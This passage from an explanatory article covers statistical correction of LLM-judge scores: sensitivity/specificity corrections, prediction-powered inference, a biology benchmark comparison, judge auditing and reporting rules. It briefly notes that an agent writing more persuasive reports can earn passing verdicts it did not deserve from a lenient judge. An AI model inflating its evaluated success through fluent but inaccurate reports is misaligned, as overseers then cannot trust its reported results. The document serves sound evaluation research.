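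Correcting one agent's scores with error rates measured on another can make the comparison between them less accurate. Suppose two coding agents each fix the bug in half of their runs, but the second writes more persuasive reports. The judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both agents, but its specificity is 0.80 for the first and 0.50 for the second. The judge will pass 55% of the first agent's runs and 70% of the second's. Correcting both scores with the first agent's error rates gives 50% and 71%, which increases the second agent's false lead from 15 points to 21.

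A developer can detect this by labelling some runs from each agent and comparing the two values of J. The labelling adds back much of the work that a shared correction saves, but it is worth doing because judges are known to over-credit fluent reports, and there is no reason to expect all agents to be equally fluent. The judge's error rates can also change when the provider updates the model or when the developer edits the prompt.

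### Prediction-powered inference

A different method uses the human labels more efficiently. Prediction-powered inference starts from the judge's average over many runs and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled ones:

estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled runs − (judge's average − human average, both on the labelled runs)

Suppose the judge gives 1,000 runs an average score of 4.1 out of 5. On 100 randomly chosen runs that humans also scored, the judge averages 4.2 and the humans average 3.6. The judge scores these runs 0.6 points too high on average, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 runs is 4.1 − 0.6 = 3.5. This method doesn't require the judge's sensitivity or specificity, and it works for any score you are willing to average.

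A tuned version, PPI++, decides how much to trust the judge:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled runs − judge's average on the labelled runs)

If λ is 0, the judge has no effect, and if λ is 1, the result is the plain version. The software chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a useless judge gets a λ near 0 and does little harm. Using the variance formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, one can compare the methods on the earlier example of 1,000 judged runs and 100 human labels:

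| Method | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|
| Correction with sensitivity and specificity | ±10.1 |
| Human labels alone | ±8.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±7.6 |
| Tuned version, with λ of about 0.62 | ±6.7 |

The tuned version gives an estimate as precise as 176 human labels would without a judge. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, even the plain version always has a smaller variance than the correction based on sensitivity and specificity. That correction uses the labelled runs only to estimate the judge's error rates, and leaves out the direct evidence that 71 of the 100 were good.

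That evidence helps only if the labelled runs resemble the others. Suppose the labels come from last month, when the agent succeeded half the time and the judge's pass rate was 5 points too high. Subtracting 5 points from today's 70% gives 65%, but the true rate is 71%. The older correction, which uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity, would still give 71% if the judge's error rates had stayed the same. Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer it for this reason. The tuned version of prediction-powered inference is the better choice for a developer who can label a fresh random sample from every agent. The older correction makes more sense when the labels are old but the judge's error rates are known to be stable.

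Fiedler tested all of these methods on real answers to multiple-choice biology questions. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The judge, Mistral Large, was poor at assessing Qwen's answers (J = 0.38) and almost useless for Gemma's (J = 0.09).

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One correction shared by both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
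| A separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction favored the wrong model with high confidence, and its estimate was much further from the true value than the raw scores were. Only the tuned method identified the better model, but it estimated the lead at three times its true size, and its interval excluded the true value. On mathematics questions, where the judge was more accurate and the models were almost tied, the tuned method's interval contained the true value. No formula can fix the scores of a judge that barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and Fiedler advises making a weaker claim in that case.

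### Auditing a judge

In October 2026, Google published a method for auditing judges that covers several of these checks. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, it has three parts:

- **Stability.** The team scores the same output several times and calculates the variance. Google takes large swings as a sign that the rubric is too ambiguous.
- **Agreement with experts.** The team compares the judge with human reviewers, using measures that correct for chance. Google warns that a lenient judge can look accurate when most of the test items are valid.
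- **More than one judge.** Separate judges score separate criteria, so that polished writing can't raise the score for factual accuracy. At least two different models also score the same output, and the team looks for places where they diverge.

This is sound advice, but an unclear rubric is only one cause of unstable scores, which can also vary because the work is borderline. Agreement between models is also weak evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. By a standard formula, five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 provide about as much information as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6) ≈ 1.5 independent judges.

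The three parts also do not correct the errors they detect. A team that finds a specificity of 0.80 still has to correct its pass rates or publish them with a clear warning.

### What to report

Fiedler and Ayyagari both propose reporting rules, one for corrected scores and the other for re-runs. Combined with the choices that affect a judge's scores, they suggest that a report should state the following:

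| Subject | Details |
|---|---|
| Judge | Exact model version, temperature and reasoning budget |
| Prompt and schema | The full text, including field names, descriptions and their order |
| Scale | The minimum, the maximum and the wording of each level |
| Evidence | What the judge saw, such as the transcript, the diff or a reference answer |
| Missing scores | Separate counts of refusals, incomplete outputs and "cannot tell" |
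| Re-runs | How many, the flip rate, and whether caching was off |
| Human sample | How many runs, how the developer chose them, how many people scored each one, what they knew, and how often they agreed |
| Judge's errors | Sensitivity and specificity for each agent, with intervals |
| Result | The raw and corrected averages, with an interval and the sources of uncertainty it includes |

Ayyagari recommends at least five re-runs. Even five identical verdicts are weak evidence of how consistently the judge scores one transcript, since a judge that fails it five times could still have a chance of over 40% of passing it on another run. Five re-runs of a few hundred transcripts do give a useful average flip rate. A comparison of two agents should use an interval for the difference between their scores on the same tasks. Checking whether their separate intervals overlap ignores that both agents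 faced the same easy and hard tasks, and so finds too many ties.

The main result can still fit in a few sentences. For the earlier example, you could write, "The judge passed 70% of 1,000 runs. Corrected with 100 randomly chosen human labels, the pass rate is 71%. The 95% interval is 65% to 78% and includes uncertainty from both samples."

The developer should also publish every individual verdict, because they may be impossible to reproduce. Ayyagari had planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older Gemini Pro model, but the platform retired the older one during the study.
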